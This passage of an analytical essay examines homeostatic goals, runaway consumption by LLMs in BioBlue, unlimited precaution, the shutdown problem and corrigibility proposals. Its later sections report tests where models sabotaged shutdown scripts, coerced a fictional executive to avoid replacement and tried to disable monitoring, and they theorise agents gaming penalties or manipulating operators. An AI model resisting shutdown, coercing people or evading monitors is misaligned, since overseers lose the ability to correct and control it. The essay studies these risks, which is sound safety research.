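Di Paolo and colleagues contrast this robot with one Di Paolo built in 2000. The neurons in the 2000 robot adjusted their own connections to keep their activity within a target range, much as Ashby's homeostat did, and artificial evolution had selected networks that stayed in range and approached lights. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first moved away from the light. This disturbed its neurons, which changed their connections until the robot eventually approached the light again, although its ancestors had never experienced such a swap. Di Paolo and colleagues say that light has positive value for the 2000 robot.

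The recovery is impressive, and no separate value system directed it. But the robot did not feed on light or need it for anything else. Light mattered to its internal stability only because the experimenter had selected for stability and light-seeking together. Selecting for light avoidance in the same way would probably have produced a robot that recovered that habit instead.

### Values that don't serve survival

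Many enactive theorists would agree that survival alone can't account for the parent or the mathematician. Di Paolo and colleagues define value by how a situation affects the viability of any precarious, self-sustaining process that generates an identity. Metabolism is one such process, but they allow for others. Varela had studied the immune and nervous systems in these terms and thought there could also be social and linguistic identities. Di Paolo and colleagues point out that although metabolism may explain a smoker's addiction, smoking isn't about survival in the way breathing is. *From participatory sense-making to language* (Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2014) extends the approach to language, which it treats as a form of adaptive social sense-making.

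On this wider view, being a parent can be part of someone's identity, so a father who stood by while his child died might survive only as someone he couldn't bear to be. Similarly, mathematics is a practice that lasts because mathematicians keep correcting each other, and a bad proof threatens it. This view describes human values much better than one based on metabolism.

It is unclear whether the viability of a practice can ground value judgments. Astrology has sustained itself for more than two thousand years, has its own standards for a good horoscope, and gives its practitioners an identity, but its persistence doesn't make the horoscopes true. A caste system can also sustain itself and shape the identity of everyone in it. Sharing water equally with a person of lower caste might threaten that system, but this is hardly a reason to think equal sharing is wrong. People need a standard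 other than persistence to tell mathematics from astrology, or a fair custom from an unfair one.

Conflicts within one person raise the same difficulty. A smoker thinking of giving up has a self-sustaining habit and a body that the habit is damaging. Each has its own conditions of viability, and the wider theory has no rule for ranking them. Di Paolo and colleagues say they don't know how different kinds of value combine into a single self, or whether there can be genuine value without autopoiesis. The smoker will probably think about her health, her children, and how much she enjoys smoking. She may conclude that the habit isn't worth it, which is a judgment about the habit and more than one self-sustaining process displacing another.

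Viability may still explain how valuing began. A creature that nothing could help or harm would have had little use for preferences, and the first preferences to evolve probably concerned things like food and poison. But the ability to judge doesn't seem to depend on having needs. A bacterium needs sugar but can't give reasons for anything. A language model can find the faulty line in a proof and explain what is wrong with it, even though it doesn't have to keep itself going. Heylighen would call this an imitation of human judgment, but even if he is right, the model can find a real fault without being in any danger.

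## Are homeostatic goals safer than goals to be maximised?

Even if viability can't ground value judgments, homeostasis may be useful to designers because it limits how much of something an agent seeks. A familiar worry in AI safety is that an agent built to make paperclips would keep turning resources into paperclips at the expense of everything else. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025) that designers should give agents target ranges rather than quantities to maximise. He had been making the argument in blog posts since 2017.

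The proposal doesn't require an agent to value its own survival. A set point can be for a room's temperature or a user's workload as well as the agent's own battery level. A program that keeps an office at 21 °C has a reason to stay on only because the office might otherwise get cold, much as the parcel robot recharges only to deliver more parcels.

### Three shapes of goal

Suppose a program decides how many hours a week an employee works. Its designer could score the result, x hours, in three ways:

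| Hours a week | Unbounded: x | Diminishing returns: 10√x | Homeostatic: −(x − 40)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 44.7 | −400 |
| 40 | 40 | 63.2 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 77.5 | −400 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | −3,600 |

Under the unbounded score, every extra hour is worth 1. Under diminishing returns, an extra hour is worth about 0.8 when the employee already works 40 hours and 0.5 when she works 100. An extra hour always adds to the score, so a program with no other goal would still assign as many hours as it could. Only the homeostatic score makes the program stop at 40 hours and take work away from someone who has 60.

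*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) recommends homeostatic scores for final goals that have a natural limit, and diminishing returns for open-ended instrumental goals such as earning money. Diminishing returns don't cap a goal, but they encourage an agent to spread its efforts. With the formula in the table, an agent that has 100 units of one good and 1 unit of another gains about eight times as much from the next unit of the scarcer good as from the next unit of the more plentiful one.

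Pihlakas also wants agents to have several targets at once. Each target can contribute at most zero to a homeostatic total, so a surplus on one can't make up for a failure on another. Squaring the gaps also favours balance. If two employees are each 4 hours over their target and a colleague can take on 4 hours, taking all 4 from one employee leaves a penalty of 16, while taking 2 from each leaves 8. Without squaring, the penalty would be 4 either way.

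An agent that has met all its targets already has the highest possible score, so it has nothing to gain from doing more until something drifts off target. Pihlakas calls this laziness and considers it an advantage. He expects it to reduce side effects and the incentive for extreme actions, and expects such agents to tolerate interruption.

### Can trained agents learn such goals?

Pihlakas built nine small simulated worlds, the first of them only a check that an agent can collect food at all. In each one an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares for 400 steps. He tested three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, each with several kinds of neural network, after about a million steps of training. For comparison he used an agent that moved at random, one that followed rules he had written by hand, and the language model GPT-4o mini, which he could afford to run only once in each world.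 These are the average scores when the layout changed from one episode to the next:

| World | What it tests | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | Collecting food without limit | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Danger Tiles | Avoiding squares that injure | −1.2 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Predators | Avoiding moving dangers | −3.8 | 19.2 | −67.3 | 18.2 |
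| Food Homeostasis | Eating neither too little nor too much | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food Sustainability | Leaving enough food to regrow | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | Balancing two needs | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, with gold | Meeting needs while collecting an unlimited good | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| The same, with gold and silver | Also balancing two unlimited goods | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
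| Food Sharing | Letting another agent eat | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The hand-written rules show that an agent can do well in the homeostatic worlds. The best trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but none did noticeably better than moving at random once they had to eat the right amount. Keeping the layout fixed raised the best score in Food Homeostasis only to −72.9. In the sustainability results, the random agent scored best because it took a while to find any food, which gave the food time to spread, and because the hand-written rules included nothing about letting it regrow.

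The scores don't establish that the trained agents ate too much. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two, as we would expect if it met neither. An agent that starves has failed to learn the task, which is a different fault from overeating. The form of the reward may have contributed to the low scores. These worlds penalise an agent for being outside the range, whereas Yoshida's agents, which did learn to regulate their energy, received a reward for each move towards the set point.

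The gridworlds show that a homeostatic goal can be much harder for standard methods to learn than an unbounded one, but not whether an agent that had learned it would be safer. Pihlakas also reports that in some experiments one algorithm did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent, which would be a serious problem in a system that people relied on for years.

### Language models that start well and drift

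*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, without a map, because finding food on a map is a skill in itself. At each step, the model received its current levels and latest rewards as text and replied with the amount of each resource to consume or harvest. Each model attempted each of the four tasks 10 times, for 100 steps per attempt.

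GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly kept a single homeostatic variable near its target despite random disturbances. They did less well at harvesting a renewable crop. GPT-4o mini let the crop grow to its maximum and then took too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much but never wiped it out.

The most striking failures came when the models had to manage two things at once. In the two-variable homeostatic task, each variable had a target of 100. The model could raise a level by consuming something, but if a level was too high it could only wait for it to fall. In one trial, GPT-4o mini did this:

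| Step | Amounts chosen for A and B | A compared with target | B compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 and 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 10 | 0 and 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 0 and 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 and 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0 and 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 and 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

In another trial the model held both variables near their targets for about 40 steps, then overconsumed B, which ended 227 above target. All three published examples of runaway consumption in this task come from GPT-4o mini. The example from Claude 3.5 Haiku is much milder. The model chose only 0 or 7 units at a time, and one variable drifted to about 15 above its target.

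The remaining task had two goods with diminishing returns, and the model could harvest a total of 10 units per step. The sensible policy was to keep the totals of the two goods roughly equal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with balanced harvests, but by step 11 it was harvesting only the first good, and it finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Adding a sentence to the instructions that recommended balance helped considerably, but some trials still failed.

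Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates. An earlier account of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta), explains that the failures start at different steps and can affect either variable, so averaging the trials would hide them. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but the failed trials could still be counted. The annotated logs contain only trials with failures, and the file for GPT-4o mini's two-variable task has at least nine sheets, apparently one per trial. If so, at least nine of its ten trials went wrong in some way, although the annotations also cover minor faults such as needless oscillation. Pihlakas and colleagues say that some trials succeeded to the end, and that a model usually didn't recover once it had started to run away.

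Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these models as resembling "runaway optimisers". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because the models were not maximising their reward. The reward correctly penalised excess, so GPT-4o mini did worse with every portion of B. The most convincing explanation they consider is that the models increasingly copied the pattern of their own recent actions. The portions of B grew by 5 at a time, from 15 to 20, 25, 30 and eventually 325. In a trial with the two goods, GPT-4o mini's choices went from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until they reached 0 and 10 at step 6 and stayed there for the rest of the trial. In both cases, the model seems to have continued a number sequence until it reached a limit, if there was one.

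Another of their explanations is that developers train language models on simple sums of rewards, which would favour putting everything into one objective. That could explain why the models neglect one of the two goods, but not why they consume ever more of something that lowers the total. The models didn't need their earlier messages to do the task, so a simple test of the copying explanation would be to show them only the current levels. Even if the test supported that explanation, it would still be unclear why copying didn't also spoil the single-variable task. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* calls this an open question.

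Newer models may do much better. Both models here received their targets in instructions, not through training on a homeostatic reward, so the experiment shows that telling an agent to stay within a range doesn't ensure that it will. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training language models with homeostatic or diminishing-return scores, but this is still a hypothesis.

### The problem of unlimited precaution

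Suppose that an agent did pursue a homeostatic goal faultlessly. It might still go to extremes to protect what it had achieved. Imagine a program that keeps a museum's storeroom at 20 °C, with the square of the deviation as its penalty. There is a 1 per cent chance that the cooling will fail and the room will reach 30 °C, at a loss of 10², or 100. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the program acquires a backup system that cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.1, so the program gains 0.9. It can then go on:

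| Backup systems | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Gain from the latest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.009 |

A program with a bounded goal can still take precautions without limit, because the gains from extra systems shrink but never reach zero. If its scoring doesn't penalise extra systems, the program will keep acquiring them, along with the money, electricity and control over the building that they require. It will also always have something to gain from another thermometer, because it can never be completely sure that its readings are right.

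The bound does help somewhat. All possible precautions together are worth at most 1 to this program, so it would not take one that carried a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 on another of its targets. An agent with an unbounded goal might take that gamble if the potential gain were large enough. But the bound restrains only precautions that are risky by the program's own scoring, and a very capable agent might be able to acquire a great deal at little risk to itself.

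A defender of homeostatic goals can reply that the designer should penalise surplus and side effects too. If the penalty for each backup system were 0.05, the program would buy two and stop, because the third would bring only 0.009. The designer could also set a target range for spending or electricity use. Pihlakas suggests treating safety objectives as soft constraints, which an agent may trade away a little but which become rapidly more important as the deviation grows. He also mentions a method from Vamplew and colleagues in which performance counts only once the safety objectives have reached a threshold.

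A threshold could apply to the risk itself, so that the program treated a 99 per cent chance of success as good enough. It would then have no reason to buy a backup system, but it might still do so, because any plan that met the threshold would be equally acceptable, including one that took over the building's power supply. Ashby's homeostat had the same weakness.

A penalty covers only what the agent's scoring measures. A limit on the museum's spending would not cover generators that the program persuaded a neighbouring firm to install. A penalty on the program's own effort would not cover the work of a second program that it wrote to look after the storeroom and that had no such penalty. The designer could instead measure effects on the building, whichever program caused them, but somebody would then have to decide which effects to measure. Pihlakas plans a gridworld in which an agent can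 create two kinds of helper, one that respects its targets and one that maximises without limit, and has to learn to create only the first kind.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a designer could complete the list. It models an agent that maximises a *proxy reward*, an imperfect substitute for what people want. In this model, unless the designer specifies the proxy with an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe and do worse than if it had followed a policy chosen without the proxy. A homeostatic score is also a proxy, so the result seems to apply to an agent that maximises the expected value of such a score. Target ranges for spending and electricity would add only a modest number of bits.

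The same paper finds that an imperfect proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The museum, for example, might let the program control the cooling but give it no money and no access to other systems. A homeostatic goal may help most when combined with such limits. The storeroom program would lose less than 1 in expectation by having no budget for backups, so it would have little reason to work around the restriction, whereas a program maximising paperclips could lose almost everything it was trying to achieve.

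## Does a survival objective make an agent resist being switched off?

Whether an agent rewarded for surviving would resist being switched off depends on how the designer writes the reward. If an operator switches off the storeroom program, the room warms up, so even that program has some reason to stay on. An agent rewarded for surviving seems to have a much stronger reason, because shutdown ends what it is rewarded for. Some survival objectives, however, favour shutdown.

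### Survival as a goal and as a means

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives formal definitions of the two ways in which an agent can be bent on staying alive. A Type A agent follows the policy that maximises

E Σ γᵗ 1[aliveₜ]

where 1[aliveₜ] is 1 at every step on which the agent is alive and 0 afterwards. A Type B agent maximises

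E Σ γᵗ rₜ

where r is the reward for something else, such as delivering parcels, and the agent has to be alive to collect it. Survival is a final goal for Type A and an instrumental goal for Type B.

By these definitions, a homeostatic agent belongs to Type B, because its reward depends on how close its body is to the set points. It does not fit neatly into either type, though, because it may have its own good condition as a final goal without any preference about how long that condition lasts.

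Omohundro's 2008 argument is about Type B agents. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises it as the claim that almost any efficient goal-directed system will try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid destruction. For example, a chess program that aims only to win has a reason to avoid being turned off during a game, since it can't win if it stops playing. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different goals are likely to share those aims.

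Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this shows less than people think. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent may also have the goal of respecting what people want, which could outweigh the first. The thesis doesn't specify which goals an agent has or how it weighs them. Thorstad mainly asks whether an agent would refuse to shut down when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The argument needs even more support in that case, because a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals the agent might have.

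An instrumental reason to stay on also disappears if the agent can be switched off without affecting its goal. If a replacement robot would deliver the remaining parcels equally well, a robot that aims to get the parcels delivered loses nothing by shutting down. A robot rewarded only for its own deliveries would still lose reward. The replacement would not remove a Type A agent's reason to stay on, unless the agent counted the replacement as itself.

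Offering a replacement might therefore be a good way to tell the two types apart. Altman is pessimistic about tests of behaviour, because in most environments both types avoid danger in the same way. He instead feeds recordings of an agent's behaviour into a small statistical model that uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. He measures how strongly two halves of the model depend on each other, and expects a stronger dependence for Type A.

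On a simulated 10-by-10 grid, the method separated the two types perfectly, but Altman had only 30 recordings of each. The difference between the types rose from 0.381 to 0.577 in a rerun with nominally the same settings. It nearly vanished on a 50-by-50 grid, and the method failed in a simulated corridor. The method also gave false alarms for 40 to 75 per cent of the recordings from agents designed to fool it. Altman presents the detector as a first step that is not ready for deployed systems, and for now his definitions are more useful.

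### What shutdown is worth to the agent

Suppose that γ is 0.9, that the agent maximises its discounted reward, and that shutdown simply ends the reward. The value of shutdown is then 0, and the agent should resist if it expects more than 0 from continuing. The answer is different for three rewards that all seem to favour staying viable:

| Reward at each step | The agent's prospects | Value of continuing | Better option |
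|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being alive | Can live indefinitely | 10 | Continuing |
| Minus the drive | Stuck at a drive of 2 | −20 | Shutdown |
| Fall in drive | At 2, can reach 0 in one step and stay there | 2 | Continuing |
| Fall in drive | Stuck at a drive of 2 | 0 | Neither |
| Fall in drive | At 0 and can stay there | 0 | Neither |
| Fall in drive | At 0, will slip to 1 and stay there | −1 | Shutdown |

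The agent with a reward of 1 per step is Altman's Type A, and shutdown would always deprive it of future reward. The agent that receives a penalty equal to its drive can never get a total reward above 0, so it never has a reason to resist shutdown and has a reason to seek it whenever it expects any discomfort.

The reward for a fall in drive, which Keramati and Gutkin use, gives the most interesting results. By their theorem, the value of continuing is

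D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The weights in the second term add up to 1, so that term is an average of the agent's future drives, weighted toward the near future. The agent therefore gains from continuing exactly when it expects to be better off, on average, than it is now. A delivery robot with a nearly flat battery and a charger in sight should resist the off switch. With a full battery, the same robot should slightly prefer to be switched off, because its condition can only get worse.

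This pattern is awkward for operators. A comfortable robot is easy to switch off, but operators often need the off switch when something has gone wrong, and a robot that is damaged or overheating but expects to recover has the most to lose from being switched off.

The theory of reward shaping implies that the last two rewards favour the same policy, provided that nobody cuts the run short. Over a long run, the shaping term adds up to the starting drive, but a robot that shuts down at a drive of 2 never collects those 2 units. If the designer gave it those units as a final reward at shutdown, the robot would again have no reason to resist. A single reward at the last step can therefore change whether the agent resists being switched off without changing how it looks after itself at other times.

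Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a more general version of this result. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run, and a variant that already knows how its environment works. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations, and show that these agents act as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even if nobody specified that reward. The variant avoids any action that means certain death if its rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever it can if they are always negative.

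The parcel robot shows how easily this can happen by accident. If it delivers a parcel on half of its steps and gets 1 for each, its future is worth 5. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the robot gets 0 for a parcel and −1 for a step without one. This doesn't change which of two delivery routes is better, but the robot's future is now worth −5, so it does best to switch itself off. Martin and colleagues point out that this is unusual, because raising or lowering every reward by the same amount normally makes no difference to an agent.

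"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" shows that the longer AIXI lives, the safer it believes itself to be, regardless of the actual danger. An agent that had never encountered an off switch might likewise come to think one increasingly unlikely, and so have little reason to prepare for it. But AIXI can still believe that a different course of action would kill it, so operators can't rely on this effect in general.

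*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, makes the same point about ordinary agents. If shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent does better by preventing it when it expects a positive return from continuing, and by causing it when it expects a negative one. The agent is indifferent only if it expects exactly 0. A homeostatic agent that can stay at its set point forever is a rare example, but even a slow leak in its battery would end its indifference.

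Designers often add a penalty for the terminal state to make an agent avoid death, but the penalty can give an agent that was neutral about the off switch a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it. If the penalty is 100 and applies however the agent comes to stop, every agent in the table should resist, including the one that expects only a loss of 20 if it keeps running. If the designer exempts shutdown by an operator, a robot that expects its battery to run out has a reason to get an operator to switch it off first, perhaps by misbehaving.

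An agent rewarded for something other than survival can also end up protecting its existence. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider agents that can alter their own inputs and whose program the environment can change. They conclude that, under reasonable circumstances, a reinforcement-learning agent of this kind behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. The likely reason is that once an agent can give itself the highest possible reward for ever, only damage to its program can stop it. By contrast, a robot with the homeostatic reward that fixed its gauge at the set point would gain reward once, then have nothing more to gain and nothing to lose by shutting down.

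### Can a designer make the agent accept the switch?

*Corrigibility* is an agent's readiness to let its operators correct it or switch it off. Thorstad lists the criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it develops. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower version, in which the agent should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

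Thornley also proved a theorem that closely matches the table. Under a few assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the button.

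One way round the theorem is to compensate the agent for what it loses when it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, notes that Soares and colleagues found a general way to make an agent indifferent to shutdown by adding a term to its utility function. For the agent with a reward of 1 per step, the term would have to be worth 10 at shutdown. With 9 the agent would still resist, and with 11 it would try to get switched off. For a homeostatic agent, the term would have to keep changing with the agent's condition and prospects.

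Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead rely on the agent's uncertainty about its own goal. Suppose a robot wants to do what a person would value, and thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for her to decide, and she stops the action only when it is bad, the expected value is 6, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working. If she judges wrongly in a fraction e of cases, the value of waiting falls to 6 − 10e, so the robot should still wait if e is below 0.4. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she makes fewer than one mistake in a hundred.

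The result depends on whether the robot can get the same information elsewhere. If it can, it might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this condition themselves.

None of this helps with an agent whose goal is its own survival. A person who reaches for the switch gives the robot in the example evidence about its goal, but a Type A agent already knows that being off is the opposite of its goal. Her decision also gives a homeostatic agent no information about its temperature. A designer could perhaps leave the set points uncertain and have the agent learn them from people, but then the agent's objective would partly be to serve people's wishes.

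In a related reply to Thornley, Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people will take a request to shut down as a warning that something may be badly wrong, and may also care about the request itself. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. The comparison is reasonable for an agent with some regard for people, but a pure survival objective includes no such regard.

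A designer could also put acceptance of shutdown above everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if shutdown leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0, no single reward signal can satisfy all five criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues in every environment of a broad class. It proposes several separate signals in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety signals. Candia-Rivera's interoceptive agent has a similar priority layer, but it puts the agent's own stability first. For such an agent to be corrigible, accepting shutdown would have to rank above stability, and survival would no longer be its highest goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a method that is supposed to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates and shutdown. If the method works for any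 goal, it could apply to survival too, but the agent would presumably then look after itself only as long as nobody told it to stop.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays the end of the run. The reward favours agents that make each possible length equally likely and collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. The trained agents came close to the best possible results on both. Thorstad objects that an agent trained this way will choose a shorter run about half the time, even when it could collect far more coins in a longer one.

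Combining this method with a reward of 1 per step alive would leave the agent with no goal, since all lives of the same length earn the same reward. With a homeostatic reward, the agent could still try to stay in good condition while it ran, without preferring a longer or shorter run. But a flat battery also ends a run early, so an agent neutral about every cause of an early end would have no reason to avoid one. The designer would have to make the agent neutral only about the operator's switch, which brings back the incentive to get an operator to press the switch before the battery fails.

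### Shutdown tests on language models

Most experiments on resistance to shutdown use language models, which have no survival reward. Palisade Research, an independent lab, ran one of the best-known tests in 2025. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. In early trials, according to Chin, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

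Thorstad describes the fuller study of thirteen models that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. Without an instruction to comply with shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. With that instruction, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, whereas Chin says it stayed at about 90 per cent under strengthened instructions. The two figures may come from different versions of the instructions. Either way, Grok 4's behaviour is weak evidence about language models in general.

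A simple explanation for the high rates without an instruction to comply is that the researchers told the models to finish a task and mentioned a shutdown that would interrupt it, without saying which mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable system.

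DeepMind's models complied with shutdown even after being told plainly what it meant for them. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing that. Palisade, however, found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, and called this survival behaviour. The DeepMind result seems more informative because its explanation of shutdown was plain, whereas "never run again" may have suggested only that the maths problems would remain unfinished for good. Neither finding rules out that some models give some weight to their own continuation.

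Ambiguous instructions are a less convincing explanation for the results of a test that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in June 2025. The researchers gave sixteen models from several companies access to a fictional firm's emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and several models tried to coerce him into cancelling the plan. No reasonable reading of their instructions allowed this. But the researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to do it made it less common but did not eliminate it. Claude also did it much more often when, in its reasoning, it treated the scenario as real than when it suspected a test, so low rates in tests may somewhat understate the risk.

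Other results suggest that the strength of the assigned goal matters. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported tests in which it gave o1, an earlier OpenAI model, a strongly worded goal and evidence that it would be replaced. The model acted to preserve itself in about 2 per cent of runs and tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1 per cent. This is roughly as expected if the model protected itself in order to reach its goal.

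Newer models do better on at least one of these tests. Chin reports that in a follow-up study of May 2026, Anthropic lowered the rate of coercion from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. More recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. The finding that stories could help fits the view that these models partly imitate characters from human writing, as the models in the Sugarscape simulation also seemed to do. But Anthropic's researchers found other harmful behaviour in different scenarios, and Chin thinks that removing one symptom may leave its cause in place.

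These tests provide only indirect evidence about agents with a survival objective, because the systems tested had no survival reward. Any resistance must have come from the task, from imitation or from habits such as working around obstacles. The tests do show that a system with tools can recognise a coming shutdown and act against it without a survival goal. A survival reward would presumably add a further reason to resist, but the tests can't show how strong it would be. A deployed language model also collects no reward while it works, so switching it off doesn't cut off future reward as it does in the calculation. Its response depends instead on habits left by training. Palisade's December 2025 test of a robot also found some resistance, but it has the same limitation because the robot had no reward for preserving its body.

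### The dispute over the risk

Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents that can be damaged and can die, and they acknowledge that such an agent "might resist shutdown or correction". They think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some human priorities. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible losses to be careful about drastic actions in general.

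The last point can work against them. They treat a terminal state as infinitely irreversible, so an agent that had learned to dread irreversible losses should dread permanent shutdown more than almost anything else. But their definition of mortality counts a state as terminal only if nobody can bring the agent back from it. An agent with good reason to believe that its operators would restart it could therefore treat shutdown as something like sleep. This would make routine maintenance easier, but it wouldn't help when the operators wanted to replace the agent or retire it for good.

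The calculation supports Pihlakas's expectation that homeostatic agents will tolerate interruption, but only for agents already at their set points. The result also depends on whether the agent's score stops at shutdown. Suppose the program in the museum loses the square of the deviation at every step, and the room would settle at 25 °C without it. If the score stops at shutdown, the program can only benefit from being switched off. If its designer has the score keep counting the room's temperature after shutdown, the program loses 25 per step once it is off, or 250 in total when γ is 0.9, so it has a strong reason to stay on. Bounded goals therefore don't guarantee that an agent will accept being switched off, even if they reduce how much it can lose.

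Heylighen rejects the instrumental argument itself. He thinks no agent could let a single fixed goal determine all its decisions and still be intelligent enough to handle the real world. An agent that tried to remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs, and all the ways its countermeasures might interfere with each other. The possibilities multiply so fast that no computer could examine them all. Language models avoid this problem by going straight to plausible next steps, which they have learned from people, and Heylighen thinks these will usually be acceptable too.

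This is a good argument against an agent that plans for everything, but resisting shutdown requires much less planning. An agent can notice a person reaching for its switch without listing every obstacle, and the models in Palisade's test noticed the shutdown because somebody had told them about it. A rough rule such as "stay on until the work is finished" would be enough to make an agent resist.

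Heylighen is also reassured because he thinks current AI systems have no drive to maintain themselves. Even if he is right, giving an agent a survival objective would add that drive. Thorstad's doubts don't apply to such an agent either, since they depend on the agent having goals such as respect for human preferences.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether agents trained on a homeostatic reward resist an off switch. Altman's simulated grid contained a shutdown trap, and one of his agents aimed only to stay alive, but his results concern the detector, not how often each agent avoided the trap. An experimenter could easily adapt Yoshida's food-dispenser task by adding a signal that shutdown is coming and an action that prevents it at a small loss to the agent, then comparing agents with different rewards and energy levels. If the calculation is right, agents rewarded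 for each step alive should take that action at any energy level, while agents rewarded for a fall in drive should take it only when they are far from the set point and expect to recover, unless a penalty for dying also applies to being switched off.

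## Would agents that can be harmed care about others?

Man and Damasio thought that a vulnerable robot would not be dangerous if it also had empathy. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing antisocial robots*, go further and argue that a machine can't have full empathy unless it is vulnerable. Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise what people feel and to respond in a suitable tone. They think this leaves out feeling and encourages sociopathic behaviour, because a machine that only models suffering has no reason of its own to avoid causing it.

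Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that human sociopaths also learn to read other people's emotions without sharing them. Damasio, who co-wrote the 2023 article, told her that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". However, sociopaths are dangerous partly because they want things for themselves that they can get by hurting people. A machine with no needs lacks that motive, which weakens the comparison. Giving it needs without any concern for others might make it more like a sociopath.

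### Adding another agent's need to the drive

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent can take account of a partner in two ways. It can observe the partner's internal state, which researchers call *cognitive empathy*. Or the partner's state can enter the agent's own drive, which they call *affective empathy* or *homeostatic coupling*:

D = D_own + w · D_partner

The coupling weight, w, sets how much the partner's need counts for the agent. If w is zero, the agent gains nothing by relieving the partner's hunger, even if it has full information about that hunger.

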